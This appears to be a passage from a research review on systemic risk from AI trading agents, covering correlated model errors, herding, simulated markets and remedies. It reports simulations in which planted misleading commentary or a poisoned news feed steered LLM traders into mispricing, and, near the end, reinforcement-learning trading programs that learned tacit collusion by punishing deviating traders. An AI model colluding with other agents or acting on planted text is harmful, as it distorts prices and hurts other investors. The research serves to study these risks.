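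Managers also know more about each other. Goldman has tracked the performance of its hedge fund clients since 2016, and now tells clients within hours how the most crowded positions are moving. But the information arrives after the selling has begun, and it could make the selling worse by helping traders sell ahead of others, as in Pedersen's example.

It is harder to say how lenders have changed, because margin agreements are private. Situational Awareness's lenders were still willing to finance a single crowded theme at fourfold leverage. Risk models may not have improved enough either. After the losses of 15 October, Marco Laicini of Goldman's prime brokerage noted that three one-in-five-year events had occurred within ten months. He concluded that the industry's value-at-risk models understate extreme losses.

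### Multi-manager funds and loss limits

Multi-manager firms such as Millennium and Citadel divide their money among many teams that trade separately. They typically cut a team's capital quickly if the team loses more than a set amount. This protects the firm, but it could make many teams sell at once.

Suppose a team has $100 million of long and short positions, and its firm halves them after a loss of $5 million. The team closes $50 million of positions, or $10 for each dollar lost. A fund that keeps its leverage at 8:1 closes $8 for each dollar lost, so a strict loss limit can force as much selling per dollar lost as heavy borrowing does. Losses below the limit don't force any selling, but a larger shock could push teams at several firms past similar limits on the same day.

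These firms may also share positions that no team chose for their own merits. A-Team Insight's panel mentioned the ready-made baskets of stocks that brokers sell to multi-manager funds for hedging factor exposure. Two teams with different ideas about companies can both be short the same basket, and both lose if a third team has to buy it back.

Unlike a single-strategy fund in 2007, though, a multi-manager firm can move money from a losing team to another, which may buy what the first is selling. According to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026), Balyasny lost 3.4% in October 2026 and Millennium lost 2.3%, while Citadel's Wellington fund gained 1.7%. Hedgeweek's *Point72, Millennium and Citadel post gains amid November market selloff* reports that all three firms made money in November. If loss limits had set off a spiral of selling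 across these firms, most of them should have lost money together.

Monthly figures can hide a few days of heavy losses, as they did in August 2007, and firms rarely announce when a team reaches its loss limit. In one case that became public, Millennium decided to withdraw more than $1.5 billion from two outside managers, Troluce and Axebrook, after both lost money. A withdrawal like that forces a manager to sell even if its lenders are satisfied and its positions would have recovered.

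## How alike AI models are in their judgements and errors, 2021 to 2026

Researchers can test AI models for correlated errors, which are mistakes that different models tend to make on the same questions and in the same direction. They can put the same questions to many models and count how often the models make the same mistakes, before any of them trades. Outsiders could not compare the 2007 funds' models this way because those models were secret.

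### When everyone uses the better algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, as a farming region might rely on one crop. Concern about it predates today's AI agents. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that firms can all end up worse off by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the judgement each firm would otherwise use.

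In the standard example, two firms each want to hire the best applicant from the same group, and chance decides which firm picks first. Each firm's managers identify the best applicant 60% of the time, independently of the other firm's managers. An algorithm ranks the best applicant first 70% of the time and second 10% of the time.

If both firms use the algorithm, the one that picks first has a 70% chance of hiring the best applicant. The other takes the second name on the same list and has a 10% chance. Each firm is equally likely to pick first, so each has a 40% chance overall. If both rely on their managers, the firm that picks first has a 60% chance. The other has a 24% chance, because the best applicant is still available 40% of the time, and its managers then choose that applicant 60% of the time. Each firm's overall chance is 42%.

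| One firm's chance of hiring the best applicant | The other firm uses the algorithm | The other firm uses its managers |
|---|---|---|
| It uses the algorithm | 40% | 49% |
| It uses its managers | 39% | 42% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and end up with 40% instead of 42%. The algorithm finds the best applicant more often than either firm's managers do, but when it misses, it usually misses for both firms.

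The loss in this example is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) suggests that this may be typical of hiring. It proves a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. Trading could be worse, because traders who make the same mistake move the price and so change the value of everyone else's positions, whereas an employer's mistake does not change how good the applicants are.

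In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues suggested that if many employers screen applicants with the same model, they may all reject the same people. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* with 20 large language models (LLMs), the text-trained foundation models behind most AI agents. The models rated CVs for real job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% had none, although some of them may have been poor candidates.

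Kim and colleagues also found that the firms hired worst when they all used one LLM and best when they used the newest models from different companies. Those models had more errors in common than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

### Where agents can be alike

Two AI trading agents may run on the same model, with identical weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds), or on different models trained on much the same text. They may also use the same prompts, surrounding software or risk rules, or read the same news. They can match in any one of these respects and differ in the rest.

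Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, divide an agent's decision into three steps. The agent turns market data into features, combines the features into a forecast, and turns the forecast into a position. Two agents that use the same features but weigh them differently can make different forecasts in calm markets. But they also overlook the same things, so Qiu and Han expect their forecasts to converge under stress. If so, comparing forecasts on ordinary days would understate the danger. So far this is a theoretical argument, without evidence from agents that trade real money.

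The last step in their model shows how agents can sell together while disagreeing. Without trading costs, the rule is

position = forecast return ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

Variance is the square of volatility, and all the agents estimate it from the same past prices. If the estimate doubles and forecasts stay the same, every agent halves its position, so optimists sell half their shares and pessimists buy back half the shares they shorted. Trading costs slow this adjustment without changing its direction. Value-at-risk limits have a similar effect.

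### Agreement on wrong answers

Most of the evidence concerns the models themselves. Kim and colleagues counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. Counting all agreement would have been misleading, because two good models agree whenever both are right.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
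| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The best-known figure, 60%, applies only to the 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. The Hugging Face figure is lower because most of its questions had ten possible answers, which made chance agreement much rarer, but the Hugging Face models agreed more relative to chance.

Two models from the same company agreed more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Models also agreed more often if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, by about 13 points on HELM and 5 on Hugging Face.

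Some pairs of models were alike for no apparent reason. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An investor who consulted both models would hardly have got a second opinion.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether better models make more similar mistakes. They first had to remove the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Their measure builds on this formula:

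similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually matched on 91% of questions, their similarity score would be 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would. Goel and colleagues also counted two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounted for the probability each model gave to each answer.

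Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not explain the trend. They could not show what causes it, but one plausible cause is that developers train on much the same data.

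Some of the models' apparent shared errors may come from flaws in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test that Goel and colleagues also used. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and the paper attributes this kind of agreement to a flawed test. Seven questions are too few to explain the averages, but they show that a wrong answer key can make a sound judgement look like a shared error.

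These three studies used models released by early 2025, which newer models have since surpassed. Answering multiple-choice questions is also quite different from deciding whether to sell a stock.

### The trading panel

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that decision. Andrew Lo, who had studied the quant quake with Khandani, was a co-author. The researchers gave seven LLMs 64 invented trading scenarios, each with a different combination of recent price trend, volatility, analysts' opinions and gap between the stock's price and its true value. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

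Buying an underpriced stock pushes its price towards its true value, so agreement on such trades is useful. Ross and colleagues therefore estimated how strongly each model's trades responded to the gap between price and true value, and subtracted that part. They then calculated how closely the remainders moved together across the scenarios for each of the 21 possible pairs of the seven models.

The more capable the two models in a pair were on average, the more their remainders moved together, whether the researchers measured capability by MMLU-Pro scores or by users' votes in head-to-head comparisons. Having the same provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues concluded that using models from more companies would not address the main cause of the similarity.

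The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model affects more than a quarter of the data, and an ordinary regression that treats the pairs as independent will overstate the certainty of its results. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, and the panel included seven of them, so only three pairs shared a provider. That is too few to rule out a modest effect. Kim and colleagues, who had thousands of pairs, did find one.

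The link with capability also has more than one possible explanation. The listed models score from 35% to 88% on MMLU-Pro. If the weakest models trade almost at random, their trades will not match those of other models, and correlation will rise with capability even if the strong models are not converging. Averaging five answers reduces this problem but may not remove it. The remainder also includes each model's response to trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. Some of those responses may be sensible, so the panel measures similar behaviour and not only similar errors.

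### How many independent agents is a crowd worth?

Similar behaviour matters because of what happens when many agents act at once. Suppose N agents each make an error with variance s², and r is the average correlation between the errors of two agents. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are N variances of s² and N × (N − 1) covariances of r × s². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

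variance of the average = (1 − r) × s²/N + r × s²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second, so the total can't fall below the second term.

The average error of n fully independent agents has variance s²/n. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for n gives the effective number of independent agents:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/r.

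| Average correlation r | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the errors of 1,000 agents have a correlation of even 0.1, which would be hard to notice between two traders, averaging their judgements reduces error only about as much as averaging those of 10 independent agents. Suppose each agent mistakenly buys or sells about $1 million of a stock on a typical day. If the errors were independent, most would cancel, and the typical net total would be about $32 million. With a correlation of 0.1 it would be about $318 million, and with 0.5 about $707 million. Each agent is as accurate as before, but the market has to absorb far more trading in one direction.

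In Ross and colleagues' panel, the variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010. The ratio implies an average correlation of about 0.48, so averaging an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones. The standard deviation of that average would still be about 69% of a single model's. Ross and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of two to eight models from the panel and found that the variance of the groups' averages closely followed the formula. But the groups all came from the same few models, so the test can't show that other models would have the same floor.

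### Copies of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how correlated the errors of copies of a single model were. In its simulated prediction market, agents bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. With ten copies of a small Llama model from Meta, the average error correlation was 0.70 and the effective number of independent agents was 1.4. Using 40 copies hardly changed this. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

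The copies did not always give the same answers, because LLMs choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, while accuracy fell by about two points. At 1.5 the correlation was only 0.21, but accuracy fell to 62%.

Much of the similarity seems to come from a late stage of training, when developers adjust a model towards answers that people or other models have rated highly. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same open models from before and after this stage. The correlation between copies of a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) rose from 0.47 to 0.75, and accuracy rose from 68% to 78%.

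Different models agreed less than copies of the same model did. Across four families of small models, the correlation was 0.68 within a family and 0.40 between families. From these figures, we estimate that a thousand agents from one family would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent agents, and a thousand spread evenly over the four families to about 2.1. Even if every agent came from a different family, they would be equivalent to only 2.5.

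The questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which may make shared errors more frequent than in other tasks. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar in forecasting. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. It cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but these come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Part of any such correlation is unavoidable, because if several forecasters correctly give an event a 30% chance and it happens, they all err in the same direction.

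### The same prompts and the same news

*AI and Financial Fragility* (McClellan, 2025) has the most direct measurement of how alike AI models' stock forecasts are. McClellan asked eight models from the United States, Canada, France and China to predict prices for nine companies and two index funds, from one day to one year ahead. Every model got the same short prompt, with a past price and four economic indicators.

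The forecasts of every pair of models were positively correlated on average, with the lowest average, 0.27, between Claude and Mistral. GPT and DeepSeek, which come from different countries, had a median correlation of 1.0, though in one case their correlation was only 0.13. Agreement was strongest for forecasts one day ahead. At one month, most models still agreed almost perfectly, but Claude's median correlation with each of the others was below 0.1.

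These numbers probably overstate how alike the models' judgements are. A sensible forecast of tomorrow's price is close to today's, and the prompt gave every model the same starting price. Some correlations are also based on very few points, because each time span had only five periods. The results apply to firms that use a common prompt with little information, and real trading agents receive much more.

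Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* varied only the documents that trading agents retrieved. The agents saw the same past cryptocurrency prices, followed the same fixed risk controls and could not communicate. The average correlation between their actions was 0.04 when they shared no documents and 0.41 when they shared all of them. By the formula above, the effective number of independent agents among 1,000 would fall from about 24 to 2.4. Average profits did not consistently improve. The exact figures may not carry over to shares, but the design separates the effect of the documents from that of the model unusually well.

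Agents may also watch each other. In a well-known experiment, people who could see which songs others had downloaded chose differently from people who could not. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) ran a similar test with LLMs that recommended items. When the LLMs saw a running count of recommendations, their choices moved about nine times as far from their independent judgement as people's had. When the display also ranked the items by popularity, their choices moved about four times as far as people's. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, moved less than other models but still more than people. The tasks differed from those in the original experiment, so these multiples are only rough.

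Prompts can also make agents less alike. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. The correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, almost as much as when they mixed two model families, with no loss of accuracy. Conversely, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that a 2026 stress test by M. Apte found that shared prompts concentrate the actions of LLM trading agents.

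*TrustTrade* (2026) offers some evidence that agents on one model need not trade alike. Its agents all used GPT-4o-mini, but with different data sources and different amounts of analysis, and they often made different decisions under identical market conditions in early 2024. A crowd of such agents could still be unsafe, because agents whose actions have a correlation of only 0.1 would also disagree most of the time.

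Ross and colleagues write an agent's remainder as the sum of a part shared by its model family, a part shared by all agents, and a part of its own. The first two parts cause correlation between agents. Mixing families removes the correlation due to the family part between agents on different models, but not the correlation due to the part that all agents share. In their simulated markets, the main thing that all agents had in common was their starting portfolio, so they reached the limits on their cash or shares at about the same time and responded alike, whichever model they used. Overlapping holdings had a similar effect on the funds of 2007.

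### Selling on the same headline

In 2007, funds usually kept their forecasts separate from their risk rules, but many AI agents combine the two. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and the released code for seven. None of the seven programs enforced a limit on losses or position size outside the LLM. When the same model controls both what to buy and when to sell, an error of judgement shared by many agents can directly cause them to sell at the same time.

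Wang and Saxena gave each of three models from different developers, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a position in a stock and then a fake headline. All three sold the whole position, and did so again after reading the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes in 2000. Selling on apparently disastrous news can be reasonable, and human traders fell for the Emulex release too, but they read at different speeds and some call the company first. Agents that react within the same few seconds leave less time to correct a false story.

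### How many investors use the same model

Whether these correlations matter in real markets depends on how many agents run on each model. Of the 15 designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 12 use the same model family. Builders copy these designs, and the most popular has more than 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Trading with AI agents has also spread quickly among ordinary customers. The brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI agents by September 2026, but that count does not separate accounts by model.

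The clearest real case of a shared model is a cryptocurrency platform. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts there that traded users' own money for 21 days in February and March 2026, all using the same model, Qwen3-235B. They traded 12 memecoins, which are joke cryptocurrencies with no business behind them, and called the model 7.5 million times, or about 100 times a day per account. Because the model's weights were identical for every account, any lasting differences between accounts had to come from the users' settings and written strategies or from the software around the model.

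Agents' reliance on the same models can also be hard to see. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026), the agents that made trading decisions came from four model families, but they delegated research to sub-agents that ran on a common set of models regardless of the main agent's family. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for about 85% of the recorded research steps. An investor who chose a main agent from another company could still have been acting mostly on research from OpenAI's models.

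None of these counts covers hedge funds or banks, whose trades are much larger. These firms are also unlikely to correct the problem through their own choice of models. Ross and colleagues point out that each firm has a reason to use the most capable model available, even if everyone would be better off with more variety. A fund that switched to a weaker but unusual model would bear the whole cost in lower returns, while others would get most of the benefit of a slightly less uniform market. After 2007, Stein made the same point about leverage.

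## Simulated markets of AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Agents that make the same judgements can help a market as well as harm it, because agreement on a correct judgement brings a price closer to its true value. Comparing models' answers to test questions can't show which effect is larger, because it leaves out how trades move prices and how the new prices change what the agents do. Researchers can't experiment on a real stock exchange, so they build small artificial markets, where they know the true value of every share and control what each trader sees.

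### The same traders with good and bad information

Ross and colleagues, whose panel of LLMs gave similar answers to invented trading scenarios, also let LLMs trade in a simulated market. It had one stock and ran for 100 rounds. The stock's true value was $100 at first, rose to $120 in round 33 and fell to $90 in round 66. Each round, every AI trader saw the current and recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. It then chose how many shares to buy or sell. The other participants were "noise traders", which traded at random, and a market maker, which quoted buying and selling prices 0.5% apart. After each round, the price changed by

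δ × (shares bought − shares sold) ÷ number of traders

where δ is larger in a market that is harder to trade in. Because of the division, 1,000 traders move the price no further than ten do if their average order is the same. The simulation can therefore show whether orders cancel out, but not what happens as AI traders control more money.

Ross and colleagues replaced the noise traders with copies of one model, a few at a time, until only AI traders were left. They did this with three models, ran each simulation five times, and measured the average gap between the price and the true value. With all three models, the gap shrank steadily as the share of AI traders grew. This table shows the results when every trader was an AI.

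| Model | Shares ordered per $1 of mispricing | Average gap between price and true value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

The model that traded most aggressively on mispricing kept the price closest to the true value. Sonnet did worst despite scoring highest of the three on general tests, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

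In a second experiment, every AI trader also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. In one version the comments were mixed, and the traders still did better than noise traders. In the other, all eight comments claimed that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high and that traders should use a lower one. If the true value is $120 and the price is $100, a well-informed trader buys, but a trader misled by the commentary lowers the estimate by about 27.5%, to $87, and sells.

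With mixed commentary, every order that the AI traders placed pushed the price towards the true value. With misleading commentary, only 68% of Gemini's orders did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. The gap between price and value now grew with the share of AI traders, reaching five to seven times the baseline when they made up the whole market.

This multiple is hard to interpret. Ross and colleagues describe the baseline as a market of noise traders, who don't react to the true value. If the price started at $100, the baseline price should have missed the true value by at least $10 on average, and five to seven times that is $50 to $70. But if the AI traders had pushed the price down only as far as the commentary implied, it would have been off by $26 to $31. Either they kept selling well past that point, or the baseline price followed the true value more closely than random trading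 would. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size, but it too rests on only three runs of each simulation.

The experiment was also a harsh test. The commentary told the traders what to do throughout all 100 rounds, and those in the all-AI market had no other source of information. The simulated market also had no buyers like the traditional stock-pickers who had their own views of the companies and whose buying helped end the fall in August 2007.

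The simulation also doesn't include borrowing. If a trader without debt owns $100 of shares and they fall to $90, the trader still has $90 of shares and $90 of capital, so keeping leverage constant requires no sales. The traders could run out of cash or shares, but no lender could force them to sell. Shared bad information could keep the price wrong, but it couldn't start the kind of loss spiral that probably hit the quantitative funds.

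### Copying other investors

Agents can also trade alike because they copy each other. Economists study this with a queue of investors, each of whom receives a private hint about whether an asset is good or bad and can see what the people ahead did. Suppose hints are right 70% of the time, the price stays fixed, and the first two investors both buy because their hints were good. The third gets a bad hint. Two good hints and one bad one still imply a 70% chance that the asset is good, so she should ignore her own hint and buy. Everyone behind her should do the same, so a hundred purchases can be based on only two people's information. This is called an informational cascade.

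*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, repeated classic herding experiments with LLMs in place of people. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) compares the results with those of an earlier experiment on finance professionals and reports that the LLMs copied others much less than the professionals did.

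| | LLMs | Finance professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the private hint | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions that were part of a cascade | 0–9% | about 20% |

Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. But explicitly guiding the LLMs to maximise profit could make them herd in the way that is rational for the third investor in the queue. The LLMs had also inherited some human biases.

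These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that LLMs moved further than people towards popular items when they could see what others had recommended. The tasks may explain the difference, since Hansen and Lee's agents had a private hint to rely on. The more serious limit is that the experiment gave different agents different hints. Agents that run on the same model and read the same news may all reach the same "private" opinion. If each follows it, they will trade the same way without copying each other. The experiments are also weak evidence of how agents would behave in a crisis. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* notes that no one has yet tested whether AI agents herd more under stress.

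*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated investors deciding whether to leave a mutual fund before others do. When investors withdraw, the fund may have to sell assets at low prices, and those who stay bear part of the cost, so each investor has a reason to leave if others are about to. Some of the simulated investors were LLMs. Others used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program learns by trial and error, keeping a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and coming to prefer the best.

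The Q-learning investors acted together, but they withdrew too often when the fund's assets might default. The LLMs understood the logic of the game but had different beliefs about what would happen, so their decisions were less coordinated and harder to predict. A Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview about the study (2025) calls LLMs the safer choice for financial stability. The LLMs' behavior is a counterexample to the idea that AI investors will all withdraw at once, although choosing whether to stay or leave is much simpler than managing a portfolio.

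A mix of AI models does not guarantee a calm market. *Machine Spirits* (2026) compares 15 LLMs in simulated asset markets, some with a single model and others with several. Prices in the mixed markets varied widely from run to run, even without an outside shock. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), by Ouyang and Sui, found that LLM traders in a simulated auction expected recent price changes to continue, and that the market produced bubbles like those in experiments with people. Changing the prompts to strengthen or weaken particular habits of reasoning significantly changed the size of the bubbles. Firms that share a prompt could therefore share a tendency to inflate bubbles, though a better prompt could reduce it.

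### Risk rules that act at the same time

In these experiments, agents sell because of what they believe, but Saurabh Kohli's *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* adds automatic risk rules. It simulates AI agents that invest people's savings in 20 large US companies. Kohli generated the companies' underlying returns by reshuffling blocks of real data from 1990 to 2022, and the agents' trades move prices further. In the main version, the agents manage 5% of the market. They are simple programs, not LLMs, but Kohli set the similarity of their opinions to match measurements of real models.

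Each agent holds some of its client's money in shares, between 30% and 90% depending on the client, and adjusts the mix of stocks when the client talks to it. Clients do this more often after large market moves. Every day, the agent also checks its risk rules. Half of the agents have a volatility target and reduce their shares when volatility is too high:

fraction of shares kept = target volatility ÷ estimated volatility of the portfolio, up to a maximum of 1

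Three in ten have a loss limit, which halves the client's shares after a fall of 15% from the portfolio's peak.

Each client's volatility target is 20% multiplied by the proportion of the client's money normally in shares, which gives 12% for a client with 60% in shares and 18% for one with 90%. The portfolio's volatility rises in the same proportion, so both clients reach their targets when the market's volatility reaches about 20%. If it reaches 40%, both agents sell half their shares. The average volatility in Kohli's data was about 19%, close to that shared trigger.

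Kohli calculated how much the agents' trading alone moved the market over each five-day period, and measured extreme selling by the fall that only 1% of these periods exceeded. That fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. It grows more slowly than the agents' share because price impact in the model rises with the square root of the orders the market has not yet absorbed, so four times the selling has only twice the effect.

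The agents' speed made the selling worse. Kohli compared them with a traditional automated adviser that used the same opinions but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on different dates for different clients. Extreme selling was about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large with the AI agents.

### Why fewer AI providers didn't mean more selling

Kohli calculates the effective number of independent agents as

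1 ÷ [(1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H)]

In this formula, h is the fraction of an agent's opinion that reflects the individual client, c is the fraction of the models' opinions common to all providers, and H is the chance that two randomly chosen agents use the same provider. Kohli calculated an H of 0.66 from chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the market. With h at 0.4 and c at 0.48, the formula gives 2.0, however many clients there are. Ten equally popular providers would raise this only to 3.1, and an unlimited number to 3.5.

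These figures depend heavily on h, for which Kohli cites no source. If h were 0.8, the effective number at today's concentration would be 6.1. Chatbot use is also only a rough guide to which models manage people's savings.

In Kohli's simulations, a market with two effective opinions had no more sudden selling than one with thousands. Among agents with strong opinions, extreme selling was 1.44% when they all used one provider and 2.05% when their opinions were independent.

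The main reason is that an agent with an opinion about a stock mostly moves money from one stock to another. If a shared model rates Microsoft above Apple, a million agents may buy one and sell the other, but the market as a whole hardly falls. The risk rules, by contrast, reduce all of an agent's stock holdings at once.

The second reason comes from the square-root formula for price impact. Suppose two stocks are the same size and selling one unit of either lowers its price by 1%. If the agents sell one unit of each, the market falls 1%. Now suppose shared opinions have already led them to buy four units of the first stock and sell four of the second, raising one price by 2% and lowering the other by 2%. If they then sell one unit of each, the first stock's gain shrinks from 2% to 1.73% (the square root of 3), and the second stock's loss grows from 2% to 2.24% (the square root of 5). The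 market falls only about 0.25%.

This apparent benefit of similar opinions mostly disappeared when Kohli made price impact proportional to order size. The safer conclusion is that a single provider did not make market-wide selling worse.

This conclusion has two exceptions. Kohli simulated a false signal that made agents pessimistic for five days, as a poisoned news source might.

| Who received the false signal | Largest fall it caused |
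|---|---|
| All providers | 1.22% |
| The largest provider, with 80% of agents | 1.05% |
| A provider with 40% of agents | 0.67% |
| One of ten equal providers | 0.19% |

Relying on a few providers matters a great deal when one fails, but adding more does not protect against a false signal that all of them receive. This is consistent with the misleading-commentary experiment, in which every agent read the same text.

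The other exception is that the number of providers could affect market-wide selling if firms build agents in which a shared model also decides when to leave the market. Kohli keeps opinions separate from risk rules, but the academic trading programs that Wang and Saxena inspected do not.

### What reduced the selling

Kohli then changed one feature of the simulated market at a time and compared the results with otherwise identical runs without the change. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

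| Change | Effect on extreme selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) |
| Three equal providers | +2% (±5) |
| Much more personalised opinions (h raised from 0.4 to 0.8) | +6% (±3) |
| Large random changes to each agent's opinions | +12% (±4) |
| Each trade spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Each trade spread over ten days | −36% (±10) |
| Different risk-rule settings for different agents | −52% (±6) |
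| A cap on the agents' share of trading | −35% (±4) |
| Five-day trades, different settings and the cap together | −63% (±4) |

When the agents' combined orders passed 20% of normal daily trading, the cap limited them to 10%. It applied on about 15% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two changes, because they prevented most of the surges. The combination reduced extreme selling by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, and Kohli found no measurable cost to clients.

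Randomly changing the agents' opinions backfired because the agents kept trading on the changes. At the strongest setting, they replaced their portfolios about 11 times a year, compared with about once normally, and their clients' risk-adjusted returns fell by more than two percentage points a year.

The best remedy also depends on which risk rule the agents use. When all of them had volatility targets, giving them different settings cut extreme selling by 65%, while slowing their trading cut it by only 19%. All the agents see the same rise in volatility however slowly they trade, but different settings make them respond to it at different times or by different amounts.

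When all the agents had loss limits, slower trading cut extreme selling by 34%, while giving them different settings made little difference because the clients' portfolios already spread out the triggers. A client with 90% in shares loses 15% when the market falls about 17%, but a client with 60% in shares loses that much only after a fall of 25%. Once triggered, each agent sells half its shares at once, so spreading the sale over several days helps more.

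Kohli argues that using more providers would still reduce crowding in individual stocks, but the effect was small in the simulations. Ten equal providers reduced how far the agents moved individual stocks relative to the market by 1%, or by 5% among agents with strong opinions. Only the 5% reduction was clearly different from zero. More personalised opinions reduced these relative moves by 10% and 15%, and the combined remedy reduced them by 24%. Relative moves matter for the comparison with August 2007, when market-neutral funds lost heavily while the index was rising.

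Kohli also tested which statistics might warn a regulator of market-wide selling, using 240 simulated markets with randomly chosen settings. An index built from the agents' combined orders, market volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation in later extreme selling. The similarity of the agents' opinions explained 12%, and provider concentration, which is based on how many agents ran on each model, explained none. However, these test markets shared Kohli's basic assumptions, including the form of price impact on which the index relies.

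### Positions that grow in calm markets

Qiu and Han expect agents with similar internal features to make similar forecasts under stress, and they propose a way for risk to build up unnoticed. If similar agents keep buying, prices rise smoothly, which lowers estimated volatility and leads the agents to buy more. Without trading costs, a fall in volatility from 2% to 1% quadruples their positions. If a shock returns volatility to 2%, they must sell three-quarters of what they hold. Trading costs slow the increase, and Qiu and Han suggest that many agents then reach the point of selling at nearly the same time.

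This is closer to the years before August 2007, when calm markets made high leverage look safe. Qiu and Han also propose a test to separate the effect of similar features from that of similar forecasts. One group of agents would interpret market data in similar ways and the other in different ways, but in calm conditions forecasts would vary equally within each group. If the first group sold together much more than the second after a shock, that would show that comparing agents' forecasts on ordinary days can miss the risk of joint selling.

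Their April 2026 draft describes the experiments but gives no results. The claims in its conclusion are predictions, though they are worded as findings. One is that the risk rises sharply beyond a critical level of similarity. The draft also predicts that random delays between agents would postpone simultaneous selling without preventing it. Kohli found that spreading trades over several days reduces extreme selling. Both could be right, because splitting up a sale is different from starting it later.

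### Speculators that plan ahead

AI traders could also learn to profit from causing a crash. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) describes two simulation studies he did with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. The simulated speculators know something about an asset's true value, learn to trade by reinforcement learning, and can't communicate with each other.

In the first study, the trading programs learned to collude. If all the speculators buy heavily on good news, the price rises quickly and they earn less than if they had all held back. When prices weren't too noisy, the programs learned to hold back as long as the price stayed within a certain range. If it moved outside that range, suggesting that someone had traded too much, they all traded aggressively for a while and everyone's profits fell. The threat of this punishment kept them from trading too much.

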